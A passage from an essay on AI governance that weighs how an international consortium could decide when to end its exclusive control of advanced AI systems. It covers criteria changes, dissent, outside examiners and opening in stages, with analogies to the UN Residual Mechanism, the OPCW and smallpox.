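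The founders may choose bad criteria. A test that turns out to be easy to cheat would create a bias towards opening early, and an impossible standard would create a bias towards opening late. The members therefore need to be able to change the criteria, but the rules could limit each change to tests that start at least a year later. That would make it harder to reverse a result by loosening or tightening the criteria after seeing it.

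Publishing dissent gives outsiders more evidence to judge by. A researcher who argues for waiting, despite standing to earn much more after opening, is more credible than an administrator who would lose a job. Readers would need to know roughly what each person stood to gain. But publication may encourage the defensive warnings that staff already have reason to write. To limit this, the consortium could ask dissenters for their own estimate of p and for a result that would change their minds. It could also give equal prominence to those who think it is moving too slowly.

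Surveys can let staff express disagreement at less risk to themselves. OIOS surveyed the Residual Mechanism's 169 staff, and 119 replied. About 28 per cent called coordination between its three organs ineffective or somewhat ineffective, which reflected badly on their managers. When asked whether the Mechanism was interpreting its mandate in a relevant way, 73 per cent chose the most favourable answer. Many of them may have been right, but their jobs depended on the mandate, so their approval is less informative than the criticism of coordination.

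Outside examiners have less to lose from the monopoly ending than the consortium's own people do, particularly if the consortium neither chooses nor pays them, as the Gujarat audit experiment suggests. The members could set aside money at the start to pay examiners the same fee whatever they found. Fear of blame would still make examiners inclined to delay ending the monopoly.

Independent examiners are also of limited use without access. The OIOS evaluators do not answer to the Mechanism, but they could not verify how much progress it had made on its archives or how much work remained. The Mechanism had given them plenty of figures, such as the number of damaged digital files it had repaired (72,000), but anyone deciding when to close it would need to know how much was left. A consortium could similarly report thousands of completed safety tests without showing how close it was to opening,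 so the treaty should guarantee the examiners' access.

### Opening in stages

The members could also end exclusivity in several steps, for example by raising the computing threshold three times before abolishing it. If the danger, the public benefit and the private stake of a step are each a third as large, the bar for p stays the same, so the common argument that each step carries a smaller stake is incomplete.

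Stages help when the private stake is spread unevenly across them. Suppose H = 90 and D = 10 divide equally between three stages, but a total private stake of 10 does not. The consortium's people lose only 1 in the first stage, because they keep their jobs and most of their advantage. They lose 2 in the second stage and 7 in the last.

| Step | Private stake | Bar for p | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
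| First | 1 | 0.93 | year 4 |
| Second | 2 | 0.96 | year 5 |
| Last | 7 | above 1 | never |

A single decision with a stake of 10 would never have led to opening. Opening in stages gives outsiders two-thirds of the benefit within five years and concentrates the resistance at the last step. By then, other developers would have experience with fairly similar systems, so the members would depend less on the consortium for advice about that step. Early steps can also reveal problems while they are smaller, which is a stronger reason for stages than the arithmetic.

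The Residual Mechanism's plans follow a similar pattern. It offered clear proposals for handing over the daily supervision of prisoners, and all six European countries that held them accepted the idea. Its plans for the archives were less developed, partly because the choice of a host country was politically sensitive. It considered decisions on early release unsuitable for transfer because national rules differ so much that prisoners would be treated unequally. That is a good legal reason, but it means that handing over functions one at a time may never transfer them all.

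Opening in stages can also favour haste. Each small rise in the threshold may look harmless compared with the last, and the members could reach a dangerous level without ever making a decision that felt important. They also could not count on reversing a step. Every step, including any described as a technical adjustment, would therefore need the same tests and the same majority as full opening.

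### Experts who measure and outsiders who decide

If a consortium adopted all these rules, the people deciding when to end its monopoly might have no personal stake in the decision but too little knowledge to make it well, because almost everyone who understood the most advanced systems would have worked on them at the consortium. The OPCW's exceptions suggest that even an ordinary inspectorate can't easily replace its experienced people.

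Caring too little about public harm can delay opening as much as a large personal stake can. An outsider who wants a quiet life, with b = 0.5, but gives public harm a weight w of only 0.1, has the same bar as a committed scientist with b = 5 and w = 1, so both would open a year late. Choosing people for their lack of interest in the consortium could therefore lose expertise without reducing the bias.

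The best reply is that the people who measure the danger don't also have to give the verdict. The consortium's specialists could run the tests and estimate p. The member states could choose H and D, the values for how bad each error would be, because knowing how a model works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much delay the public should accept. A panel with no stake in the outcome could then compare the estimate with the bar. If the states set H = 90 and D = 10, and the panel accepted an estimate of 0.93, it would approve opening even if the specialists preferred to wait.

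This division worked reasonably well for smallpox, where the programme supplied records and outside commissions judged them. It would work less well for AI, because turning test results into a probability takes a lot of judgement, so specialists who wanted to wait could report 0.89 instead of 0.93. The outside examiners could give their own estimate before seeing the specialists'. If they said 0.95 and the specialists said 0.80, the panel could ask which results accounted for the gap and have those tests repeated. Resolving the disagreement would still be difficult, but the question would be much narrower than whether the world is ready for the monopoly to end.
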